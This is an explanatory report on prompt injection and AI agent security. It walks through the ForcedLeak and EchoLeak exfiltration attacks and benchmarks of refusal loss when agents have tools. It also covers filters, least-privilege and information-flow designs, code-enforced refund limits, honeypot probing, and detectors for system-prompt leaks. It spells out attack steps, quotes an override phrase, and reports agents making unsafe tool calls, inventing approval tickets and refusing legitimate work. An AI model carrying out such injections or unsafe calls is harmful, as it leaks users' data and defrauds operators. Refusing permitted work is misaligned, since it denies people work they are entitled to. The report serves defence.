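Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of customers and leads (potential customers). Its Agentforce platform adds AI agents that can answer employees' questions about these records. Another feature, Web-to-Lead, creates a new lead when a visitor to a company's website fills in a form. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma found a flaw in this setup, reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

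The attack begins when an outsider types instructions into the form. Later, an employee asks the agent about the new lead, and the agent reads the instructions along with the lead's details. It collects the email addresses of other leads and ends its reply with an image whose URL contains them. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends the email addresses to the outsider's server.

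For this to work, the outsider had to know that text from the form would reach the agent and that employees would ask about new leads in a predictable way. An ordinary understanding of the product is enough for both. The outsider also had to know whether the agent would handle requests outside its normal business. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma's first tests were queries meant to find the agent's operational boundaries. These tests came before the exploit and helped shape it.

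Finally, the outsider needed somewhere to send the data. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration for one had expired. Brodt and colleagues note that it cost $5 to buy. Talking to the agent was unlikely to reveal the lapse, since finding it meant checking the approved domains against public registration records.

Nothing suggests that the agent refused anything. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, reproduces the planted text, which is mainly ordinary questions, including one about mixing colours, followed by the request for an image. Brodt and colleagues classify the case as an "instruction override", but the text only gives the agent more to do, without role-play or any command to ignore earlier instructions.

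The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers, not a theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and re-securing the expired domain. Securing the domain would have stopped this version of the attack even if the agent had remained just as likely to follow the planted text, so the domain was as much a cause of the leak as the agent's behaviour.

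### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's email and documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering the victim, hidden instructions in the email told it to put private information from its input into the address of an image. As with ForcedLeak, loading the image sent the information out.

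The entry path was obvious, because anyone can send an email, but getting past the defences required more specific knowledge. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, report that the attack evaded a Microsoft classifier for detecting injections and a filter that removed links from Copilot's replies. Balashov and colleagues report that the filter missed a less common way of writing a link. An attacker who could use Copilot in their own account could learn such details by trying different formats and seeing which ones got through.

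Aim Labs' attack on Copilot was an extended variant of one that researchers had already found in a dozen products, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). An attacker who knew those cases could guess that Copilot might leak data through an image, and concentrate on the classifier and link filter specific to Copilot. General knowledge of how these systems fail can therefore replace much of the reconnaissance on a particular target.

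The obstacles were again parts of the application. Copilot is designed to find private information and put it into answers, and the published descriptions don't mention the email having to overcome a refusal by the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the vulnerability in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The timeline in Reddy and Gujral's paper records no exploitation by real attackers.

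Brodt and colleagues list four more recent attacks, from January 2026, that also began with routes the products left open to outside content. ZombieAgent reached ChatGPT through an email or file, and Reprompt reached Microsoft Copilot through a parameter in a web link. The other two reached Notion AI through an uploaded document and Anthropic's Claude Cowork through a file of instructions. The paper's table gives each attack's entry path and outcome but not the tests that led to its discovery, so these cases can't show how much anyone learned from failed attempts.

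### When an exploit needs a jailbreak

ForcedLeak and EchoLeak succeeded without a visible jailbreak because they targeted data that the models didn't treat as particularly sensitive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran banking experiments in which some of the data was more sensitive. They planted instructions telling the agent to email out different combinations of personal details, and tested six models from 2025 or earlier.

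When the instruction asked only for the customer's password, it failed on every model except Meta's Llama 4. When it asked instead for details such as the account balance and address, it succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama 4. An attacker therefore didn't need a jailbreak to get the address, but usually had to overcome a refusal to get the password.

The researchers also asked for the password together with one other detail, a simple jailbreak that hides a forbidden request among permitted ones. Most models that followed this instruction sent the other detail and withheld the password, but GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 18.75% of tests and Llama 4 in 12.5%. When the request included two other details, more models sometimes disclosed the password.

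These results also show how a refusal can guide an attacker. Someone who learns that a model protects passwords can look for a better jailbreak or, often more easily, ask for something else of value. A thief who wants to impersonate one of the retailer's customers might need only a name, an address and a recent order number, none of which resembles a password.

An attacker needs a jailbreak when a refusal is the only thing preventing the outcome. This is usually the case for forbidden text, and it is also the case for actions when the operator's rule is only in the system prompt. Suppose the retailer's thirty-day refund limit exists only as an instruction to the model. A customer who wants a refund on the fortieth day has to persuade the model to break the instruction or deceive it about the date. If the refund code also checks the date, a jailbreak can't produce the refund, and the customer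 would have to change the order record.

A jailbreak can help an attacker without forming part of the final exploit. An attacker might use one in their own chat to learn the name of an input that the refund tool accepts, then post a product answer that uses the name in a plausible instruction. The planted answer would contain no jailbreak, so a filter trained on jailbreaks would have little to detect. This preparation would be unnecessary against a model like Qwen3-4B, which often obeyed the first fake alert, but could matter against one that acts only on instructions that fit its work.

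Jailbreaking is irrelevant if the attacker wants something the model does for everyone. If a planted answer leads the retailer's assistant to treat an ineligible kettle as eligible for a refund, the assistant will request the refund without breaking any rule it has been given.

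## How refusal training and application defences work together

Refusal training targets requests that look harmful, but a fraudulent refund request can use exactly the same words as an honest one. A planted answer that makes an ineligible kettle seem eligible for a refund works because the resulting refund looks like any other. Something outside the model therefore has to distinguish fraudulent requests from honest ones.

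### What refusal training can judge

The model judges a request by its wording and the rest of the prompt. This is often enough to recognise a request for weapon-making instructions, but rarely enough to establish who is asking, whose order the request concerns or whether the retailer has authorised the payment. That information is in the login system, the order database and the refund records. The application can copy it into the prompt, but a customer can also type in a false version, and the model may act on the false one.

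Anthropic classes penetration testing and exploit development as "high-risk dual use" because professionals do both every day during authorised assessments. It says legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either, so Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block such work until the company has better controls for limiting access to known good users.

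### Whether refusals carry over to tools

Developers have trained and tested refusals mostly on text, but an agent can do harm without writing an objectionable sentence. AgentHarm, an early benchmark, tests whether agents will carry out openly harmful tasks with simulated tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. A general-purpose jailbreak template raised compliance to 73% and cut refusals from 49% to 14%.

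More recent models differ widely on the same benchmark. Without a jailbreak, *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports average scores on harmful tasks of 51.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 38.9% for DeepSeek 3.2, 10.1% for GPT-5.2 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A short jailbreak prompt reduced DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate from 47.7% to zero.

These scores don't show how much the tools matter. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) isolated the tools' effect by giving eight open-weight models the same AgentHarm requests in different settings.

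| Model | Refused in ordinary chat | Refused with the tool visible but an instruction to answer in words | Refused with an instruction to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
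| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were available. Refusals fell in all eight models when the relevant tool was visible, and fell further when the prompt told the model to use it. The researchers measured compliance in the tool settings by looking for the relevant call, so they may have counted a botched call as a refusal, and the true drop in refusals could be larger.

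The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but a request had to register as much more harmful before the model refused it. An automated attack that adds optimised text to the prompt also overcame the remaining refusals more often, and in fewer steps, than it overcame refusals in chat.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The share ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models. Command R 7B had the lowest share because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts in the tool setting also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference between the chat and tool results.

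Some of their tests concerned authorisation. A tool might require an approval ticket, and a call counted as unsafe if the model left the ticket field empty or filled it with a phrase such as "skip_approval". A model can invent a value for any field, but a program that checks tickets against a list of real approvals will reject an invented one.

Leading proprietary models do better, partly because they complete fewer tasks. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, using tasks that required a harmful action and harmless versions of the same tasks. The proprietary models carried out the harm far less often than the other models did. However, three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions, whereas nearly all the other models completed more than 90%. GPT-6.1-sol, at its high-effort setting, committed the harm in 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of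 runs it looped until it reached the step limit, a failure that an operator would mistake for caution by looking only at the harm rate.

An application can sometimes restore refusals that tool use has weakened. In models that process images, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) attributes part of the weakening to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

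### Input and output filters

A safety filter checks the wording a second time, usually with a different model, and the operator can choose how strict it is. A stricter setting blocks more attacks, but also more requests from honest customers.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared commercial filters, open-source filters and general language models acting as filters. They used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall both when a filter misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones. These are some of the results:

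| Filter | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Ordinary prompts | Harmful requests | Advanced jailbreaks | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.20 |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.903 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | About 8 |

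Azure's filter scored perfectly on harmless prompts but only 0.010 on harmful ones, which is about how a filter that blocked nothing would score. Amazon's filter caught nearly all the advanced jailbreaks but did very badly on one collection of ordinary prompts. The time per check ranged from about 0.04 seconds to almost nine seconds across the filters, and the slowest would cause a long wait before a support assistant begins to answer.

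Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater security always reduces usefulness or speed. Their comparison of different products doesn't establish this, because one product can be more secure, more useful and faster than another. In their results, the Enkrypt AI filter is fast and scores above 0.9 in every column. All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so an independent test of that result would be useful. The products have probably also changed since 2025.

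A trade-off within a single filter is easier to demonstrate. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put the Jev filter in front of a small language model and measured the output of the whole system. Jev estimates the probability that each prompt is harmful, and the operator chooses the cut-off. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

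| System | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Filter blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Filter blocks at 0.9, and checks the reply for scores from 0.3 to 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered system in the last row refused fewer safe prompts than the simple filter because it could check the reply before blocking it. For instance, the simple filter blocked the question "What is suicide?", while the tiered system let the harmless answer through. However, the tiered system also answered more than twice as many prompts labelled harmful.

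A prompt counts as "answered" here if a reply reached the user, whether or not the reply was dangerous. Of 40 sampled answers from the unfiltered model to prompts labelled harmful, 34 contained harmful content. The prompts came from fixed collections, so the 2.4% is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps revising a message.

Attacks are rare in normal traffic, so even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block more customers than attackers. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are attacks, and its filter catches all ten but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter will block about 100 legitimate messages a day, ten times the number of attacks.

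Some developers deliberately accept false alarms. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to stop. Within this margin are many harmless requests that the company would prefer to allow but blocks as a precaution, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. It still intends to allow core defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and analysing logs, and treats any blocks on that work as likely false positives.

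A wide margin makes sense where one missed request could do great damage. For the retailer, a filter strict enough to catch every dishonest complaint about a kettle would also catch most of the honest ones, and the money at stake is small.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a furniture shop's support chatbot and suggests two ways to stop a customer from using it to return someone else's order. The application can ask for the customer's credentials when the model tries to start a return, or it can prevent the model from accessing anyone else's data during the session. With the second method, a jailbroken model can still request a stranger's order, but the tool won't provide it.

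They also describe a much stricter design, the action selector. The model translates each message into one of a fixed list of actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order, and never reads the result. Text in the result therefore can't influence the model. But the chatbot fails on reasonable requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

The furniture example assumes that the chatbot's searchable documents don't include product reviews, but the kettle retailer's help collection does contain text from strangers. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who posts a product answer has no right to issue refunds, so the assistant shouldn't have the refund tool while it is reading that answer. The retailer could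 limit searches to staff-approved pages in conversations about refunds, and include visitors' answers only when the question is about a product.

Letting a model choose its own privileges is less reliable. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which the model, before starting a task, discards the tools it won't need. This reduced successful injections in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces from 152 to 20. Such a defence can't remove a tool the task requires, so the refund tool stays available in a conversation about a refund.

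### Separating untrusted text from control

Some designs let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text control what the agent does. Willison proposed the basic version, which uses two models. One plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a refined version called FIDES. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant whether other buyers have reported cracked kettles, then asks for a refund. FIDES would handle the visitors' answers like this:

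1. The application labels every piece of data by how far to trust it and who may read it. A visitor's answer gets the label "untrusted".
2. The application stores the untrusted text in a variable. The planning model receives only the variable's name.
3. If the planning model needs something from the text, it sends the variable to a second model without tools. The second model's answer inherits the "untrusted" label.
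4. The planning model can open a variable and read the contents, but everything it does afterwards then counts as influenced by untrusted text.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If the policy forbids refunds under untrusted influence, the code blocks the call, whatever the model has concluded.

CaMeL, a related design from Google and ETH Zurich, attaches more detailed records to each value. These records show where the value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that the records must satisfy (*SPA*, 2026). A policy might require that a payment address come from a trusted source.

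Costa and colleagues measured how FIDES affects task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The first four columns show the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks, and the last shows successful injections in a separate test with attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
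| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zeros exclude a few cases that the benchmark counted as successes but the researchers rejected after checking by hand. Stopping every attack reduced average completion from 84% to 50%. Completion was even lower, at 42%, when the same checks were added to an ordinary agent.

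Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Better models won't remove the rest, because some tasks require what the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES can't allow a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file.

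Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost work. *APPA* (2026) reads untrusted data in a confined side process so that the main task can continue, and reports completion rates of 64.2% to 91% with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were a random sample, a true attack success rate as high as about 0.2% could still have produced none. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Prudentia, which plans around the restrictions and separates permission to trust some data from approval to perform an action.

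These designs also leave gaps, because the second model can still give a wrong answer. If the retailer used it to find out whether the returns policy covers a kettle, a planted answer could turn a no into a yes. The FIDES paper suggests that the planning model could safely read a simple yes or no from untrusted text, because one word is unlikely to carry an injection, but a wrong yes is still enough to trigger a refund. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that reviewers most need to examine such relaxations, which keep a system usable, and that the tests of FIDES left this one switched off.

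FIDES also assumes the user is trustworthy. It could protect a customer from an answer planted by a stranger, but it doesn't protect the retailer from a dishonest customer typing in the chat window.

A simpler rule for preventing data leaks is that an agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. ForcedLeak and EchoLeak needed all three, and both used an image address to send the data out. Removing any one of the three would have stopped the leak. The retailer's assistant has to read orders and may have to read visitors' answers, so the way to send data out is the easiest to remove. The chat window can block external images and links.

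The rule doesn't cover harmful actions. An assistant with no outside connection can't send a customer's address to a stranger, but it can still refund the wrong order.

### Human approval

An operator can require a person to confirm an action before it happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* makes a similar point about "approval fatigue", though neither measures how often it happens. Even a careful reviewer can miss stolen data that an assistant has put in a draft email using characters that don't appear on the screen.

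Who approves an action also matters. If a planted instruction leads the assistant to cancel a customer's order, asking the customer to confirm will probably stop it, but this doesn't help when the customer is the attacker. A member of staff can guard against both if they see the order record and not just the assistant's summary, which the attacker may have influenced. Staff time is limited, so the retailer sends staff only refunds above £50 and needs another way to control smaller ones.

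### A refund limit in code

If each attempt to subvert the retailer's model has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If better training cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would fall to 39%, but 5,000 attempts would raise it back to 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker will do better than this by learning from each failure and worse by repeating the same failed message.

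Now suppose the refund code lets the assistant refund only the logged-in customer's own orders, up to £50 per order. An attacker with three orders can take at most £150, whether one attempt succeeds or all 500 do. The limit holds only if the code checks the right things:

- It takes the customer's identity from the login session and ignores any account number that the model supplies.
- It confirms that the order belongs to that customer and that the customer has paid for it.
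- It adds the new refund to all earlier refunds on the order, and compares the total with both the price paid and £50.
- It checks the date against the thirty-day limit, or looks for a damage report.
- It records the refund in the same step as the check, so that two simultaneous requests can't both pass.

A refund limit may give no protection if it is in the wrong place or covers too little. In the system prompt or the refund tool's description, it is only an instruction to the model, which it may not follow. In an output filter, it runs after the refund has been paid. If the limit is £50 per refund with no limit on the total, an attacker can claim £50 repeatedly on one expensive order. A limit in the refund tool also doesn't restrict a separate tool that issues store credit.

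In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose building data-flow rules into the database system. They compare this to the earlier move of basic data checks from individual applications into databases. The retailer would benefit because a new tool couldn't accidentally skip the check. Their system is early work, but an ordinary payment service that every tool has to use would give the retailer much of the same benefit.

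The limit also applies to each customer separately. If a planted answer affects 1,000 customers with one eligible order each, the retailer could lose £50,000 without any customer exceeding the limit. A daily limit on total automatic refunds would reduce this risk, but an attacker could then use it up and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

The code can't inspect the kettle either. A customer who lies about a crack may get £50, just as they might from a human employee. The retailer can estimate this loss in advance and decide whether to accept it.

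### How the layers affect one another

A limit enforced in code allows the other layers to be less strict. Once the retailer knows that a fraudulent refund costs at most £50, it can loosen its input filter so that it blocks fewer honest customers. Refusals and filters make an attacker try more often, which gives account-level monitoring more attempts to detect.

Layers add less protection than expected if they fail on the same inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a filter built on a language model is itself open to prompt injection. An attacker can also exploit a filter that makes one decision about a whole message by combining an acceptable question, such as one about furniture, with an unacceptable one. In the tiered system that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested, the same Jev model checked both prompts and replies. The second check blocked seven of the 36 replies it examined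 to prompts labelled harmful. It also blocked six replies to safe prompts. Some of the replies it passed may have been harmless, so the result doesn't prove that the two checks fail on the same inputs, but the second was much less useful than the first. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing defences both separately and together because parts that work alone can fail in combination.

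A model that resists most attacks can give its developer false confidence. If one attack in a thousand works, a developer who tries 100 attacks has about a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. The developer may then decide that the refund code doesn't need its own checks, in which case nothing else would stop the first customer who finds a successful attack.

Refusals can also break legitimate work, including security work. Willison describes a case from 2026 in which Claude, working as a coding agent, detected malware and tried to shut it down. The safety classifier had allowed the command that started the malware but then blocked the one to stop it. Refusals can undermine a secure design too. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that when its agent ran without security policies, most of the agent's failures were on tasks the model had refused.

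Model updates can change behaviour that the application relies on, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest by how much. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B. A retailer that switched between models that differ this much could lose most of the benefit of its system prompt without changing the prompt. Updates can affect monitoring too, because probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity generally need retraining for each new version, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback, so a request that worked last month might fail even if the retailer has changed nothing. The £50 limit works the same way with every model, but the retailer should repeat its tests of everything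 else after an update.

### How far to rely on the model

The argument for investing in the model is strongest where the harm is in the text itself. No refund rule can determine whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon. A model or a filter has to read it, and the model has the most context. Attacks on more resistant models also take more effort. The attacks by Hofer and colleagues, for example, succeeded far less often on GPT-5 than on a small open model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that models with stronger training may need fewer restrictions on access.

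Better design can improve refusals without new filters. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gave agents refusal as an explicit action alongside their tools and had them reason about safety first. GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from never refusing harmful tasks to refusing more than 90% of them, and completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones, respectively. The zero baseline probably exaggerates the improvement, because the comparison agents had no refusal mechanism. Still, the result suggests that developers can recover some of the refusals that models lose when they get tools.

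The argument for assuming that the model will fail is based on its lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which makes prompt injection different from SQL injection. David C argues that training, filters and markers around untrusted text only overlay that distinction on a system that doesn't have it. Blocking known phrases won't work either, because attackers can reword them endlessly. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

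Brodt and colleagues point out that SQL injection mostly affects a database, while prompt injection can affect everything the application has permission to use. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen as companies add language models to most of their applications.

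"Never fully mitigated" is a demanding standard. A shop might accept a low enough failure rate when each failure is small, just as banks tolerate some card fraud. But the refund calculation shows that a low rate per attempt isn't enough if an attacker can keep trying and the loss from one success is unlimited. The rate becomes tolerable once something outside the model limits that loss.

Deterministic safeguards enforce whatever rule the developers wrote, including a mistaken one, and FIDES shows how much useful work a strict rule can prevent. The retailer should still build these safeguards first to protect money and customer records, because it can test them fully and their effectiveness doesn't depend on how persuasive an attacker is. It has to rely on the model and its filters to control what the assistant says, where a failure is more likely to cause embarrassment than theft.

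## Detecting and limiting probing

A refund limit caps the loss from an attack, but an operator has to notice the probing to know that someone is preparing an attack. Most public evidence of probing comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put on the internet to record whoever contacts them. Honest customers have no reason to use a honeypot, so nearly everything it records is a scan, an attack or a mistake.

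### What honeypots have recorded

The security company GreyNoise ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. Starting on 28 December 2025, two internet addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints (the points at which a server accepts requests for a model) and generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for misconfigured proxies, which are servers that forward requests to commercial models using the owner's paid keys. The messages themselves were trivial:

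| Message | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states the United States has | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and the model's identity | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

Only one of these messages asks which model is answering, but the others may also help to identify it. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that early models in particular had trouble with the question about states, so a model's answer can distinguish it from others.

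Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, ran decoys of Ollama and three other AI server programs from 22 February to 3 June 2026. The decoys received about 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, that checked whether a model was running or which software version the server used. Only 446 requests, from 57 addresses, prompted a model to identify itself. About 31,000 requests were for the server's list of available models. These servers often provide the list without a password, so a scanner may not need to prompt the model at all.

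Request counts can greatly exaggerate the number of people involved. One machine sent "Hi" to eight models, 2,619 times each. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times while trying 40 different access keys. If Zenity Labs included these messages in the 60,000 requests, two machines produced nearly three-quarters of the total.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (August 2026) describes what some attackers did after scanning. On decoys of LiteLLM, a popular proxy, they used the default key to ask which model was answering, and in the same sessions they searched the running program's memory for the master key. Wiz explains that knowing the model's provider helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

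Wiz also saw attackers inject prompts into AI agents without being able to read the replies. The prompts told the agent to run a command that would contact a server the attackers controlled. If the server was contacted, the attackers knew that the agent could run commands, and they then used the agent to install cryptocurrency mining software. This is better evidence that probing leads to exploitation than the scans are, because the same attackers did both. However, Wiz did not capture the wording of the injections, and the example it published is a reconstruction.

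### Doubts about who was behind the traffic

GreyNoise attributes the 80,469 sessions to a professional attacker building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had previously been used to exploit known software flaws. It concluded that security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind a separate campaign against its honeypots. The people running that campaign tricked servers into contacting an outside machine and used a standard research service to record the contacts.

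Didier Stevens, who monitors attacks for the security training organisation SANS, found the question about states in his own honeypot logs. In *How many states are there in the United States?* (2026), he suggests that the senders wanted open models "to use them", not necessarily to exploit them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that could profit from such a search. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, traced some of the traffic on their honeypots to a marketplace that resells access to models at discounts of 40% to 60%.

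Cohen and Fogel advise companies to block a range of 256 addresses that includes one of GreyNoise's two. The overlap suggests that at least some of GreyNoise's traffic came from the same operation, but different customers of a hosting company can use neighbouring addresses. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* supports the idea that people want free access. One group sent its own AI agents' work through a decoy after running out of paid credit. Another attacker used a decoy to run an automated hacking tool against a French shopping website. Someone looking for a free model may therefore also intend to attack a third party with it.

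Zenity Labs acknowledges that researchers use the same scanning techniques. It infers a malicious campaign from the volume, the lack of any verified intent, and the fact that security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. The flags are weak evidence, because those services may flag an address simply for scanning. GreyNoise, Wiz, Zenity and Pillar Security all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in treating ambiguous traffic as hostile.

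### Scanning for servers and probing an assistant

Someone scanning for open servers will accept almost any model that runs at another person's expense, and a password on the server stops most of this scanning. But the retailer's assistant has to answer anyone who logs in as a customer, including someone probing that particular assistant to learn its refund rules.

The two activities overlap slightly. Cohen and Fogel list support and sales chatbots without logins or message limits among the attackers' targets and mention attempts to extract system prompts, but the honeypot figures don't measure how often anyone probes a product like the retailer's.

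GreyNoise and Zenity Labs recommend alerts for the short messages that scanners send, such as "hello". Such a message is suspicious on a decoy that nobody should be using, but many customers start conversations with a retailer the same way. The retailer therefore needs detectors that can distinguish probing from honest questions.

### Detectors for stolen system prompts

Attempts to extract the system prompt are among the easier probes to recognise because they often contain similar phrases. Gakh and Bahsi tested three open-source packages on 11,000 prompts that had made GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal its instructions and 1,000 ordinary prompts. They also built their own combination of the packages' checks.

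| Detector | When it raises an alarm | Leak attempts caught | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Its one classifier flags the prompt | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with repairs | Any of four checks fires | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | Two error-prone checks agree, or a more specific check fires | 83.8% | 0% |
| The researchers' combination | A reliable check fires, or two error-prone checks agree | 98.1% | 1.6% |

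These rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose some of the alarm thresholds using the same prompts they tested on, and all the attacks were variations on a few known techniques. Many of the attacks were also out of date. Only about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Gakh and Bahsi also bypassed the Rebuff check that uses a second language model to score each message. They added text that imitated the layout of the scoring instructions, which made the second model score a harmless sentence instead of the attack. The attack still worked on the main model. Using GPT-4o as the scorer didn't solve the problem, because the fault was in how Rebuff inserted the user's text into the scoring instructions.

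Even a perfect leak detector would catch only some of the probing that matters to the retailer. A customer can ask whether staff review large refunds without trying to copy the system prompt, and the answer may be more useful to a fraudster than the full prompt.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the retailer's assistant has a million conversations, and 0.1% of them (1,000) are probing. A detector catches 95% of the probing conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 probing conversations and 9,990 others, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

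The figure is low because the base rate, the share of conversations that are probing, is low. If 1% of conversations were probing, the same detector would be right in about 49% of its flags. At a base rate of 0.1% and with one prompt per conversation, three of the four detectors in Gakh and Bahsi's test would do worse than the hypothetical one. LLM Guard's flags would be right 0.8% of the time, Rebuff's 2.8% and the researchers' combination 5.8%. Vigil made no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary prompts, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. If Vigil had that error rate, only 22% of its flags would be right.

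The retailer could add a second detector and act only when both flag a conversation. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are independent, both will flag about 90% of probing conversations (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.01% of the others (0.01 × 0.01). About 90% of the joint flags are then correct, but the retailer misses about 98 probing conversations instead of 50.

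Real detectors rarely make independent mistakes. A customer might write, "Ignore my previous instructions and send the kettle to my old address." Any detector that has learned to associate the first four words with prompt injection may flag this message, so a second flag adds little evidence. Suppose the second detector wrongly flags 30% of the conversations that the first wrongly flagged:

| Rule | Probing conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
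|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two detectors with independent mistakes | About 903 | About 100 | 90% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | About 903 | 2,997 | 23% |
| Two identical detectors | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

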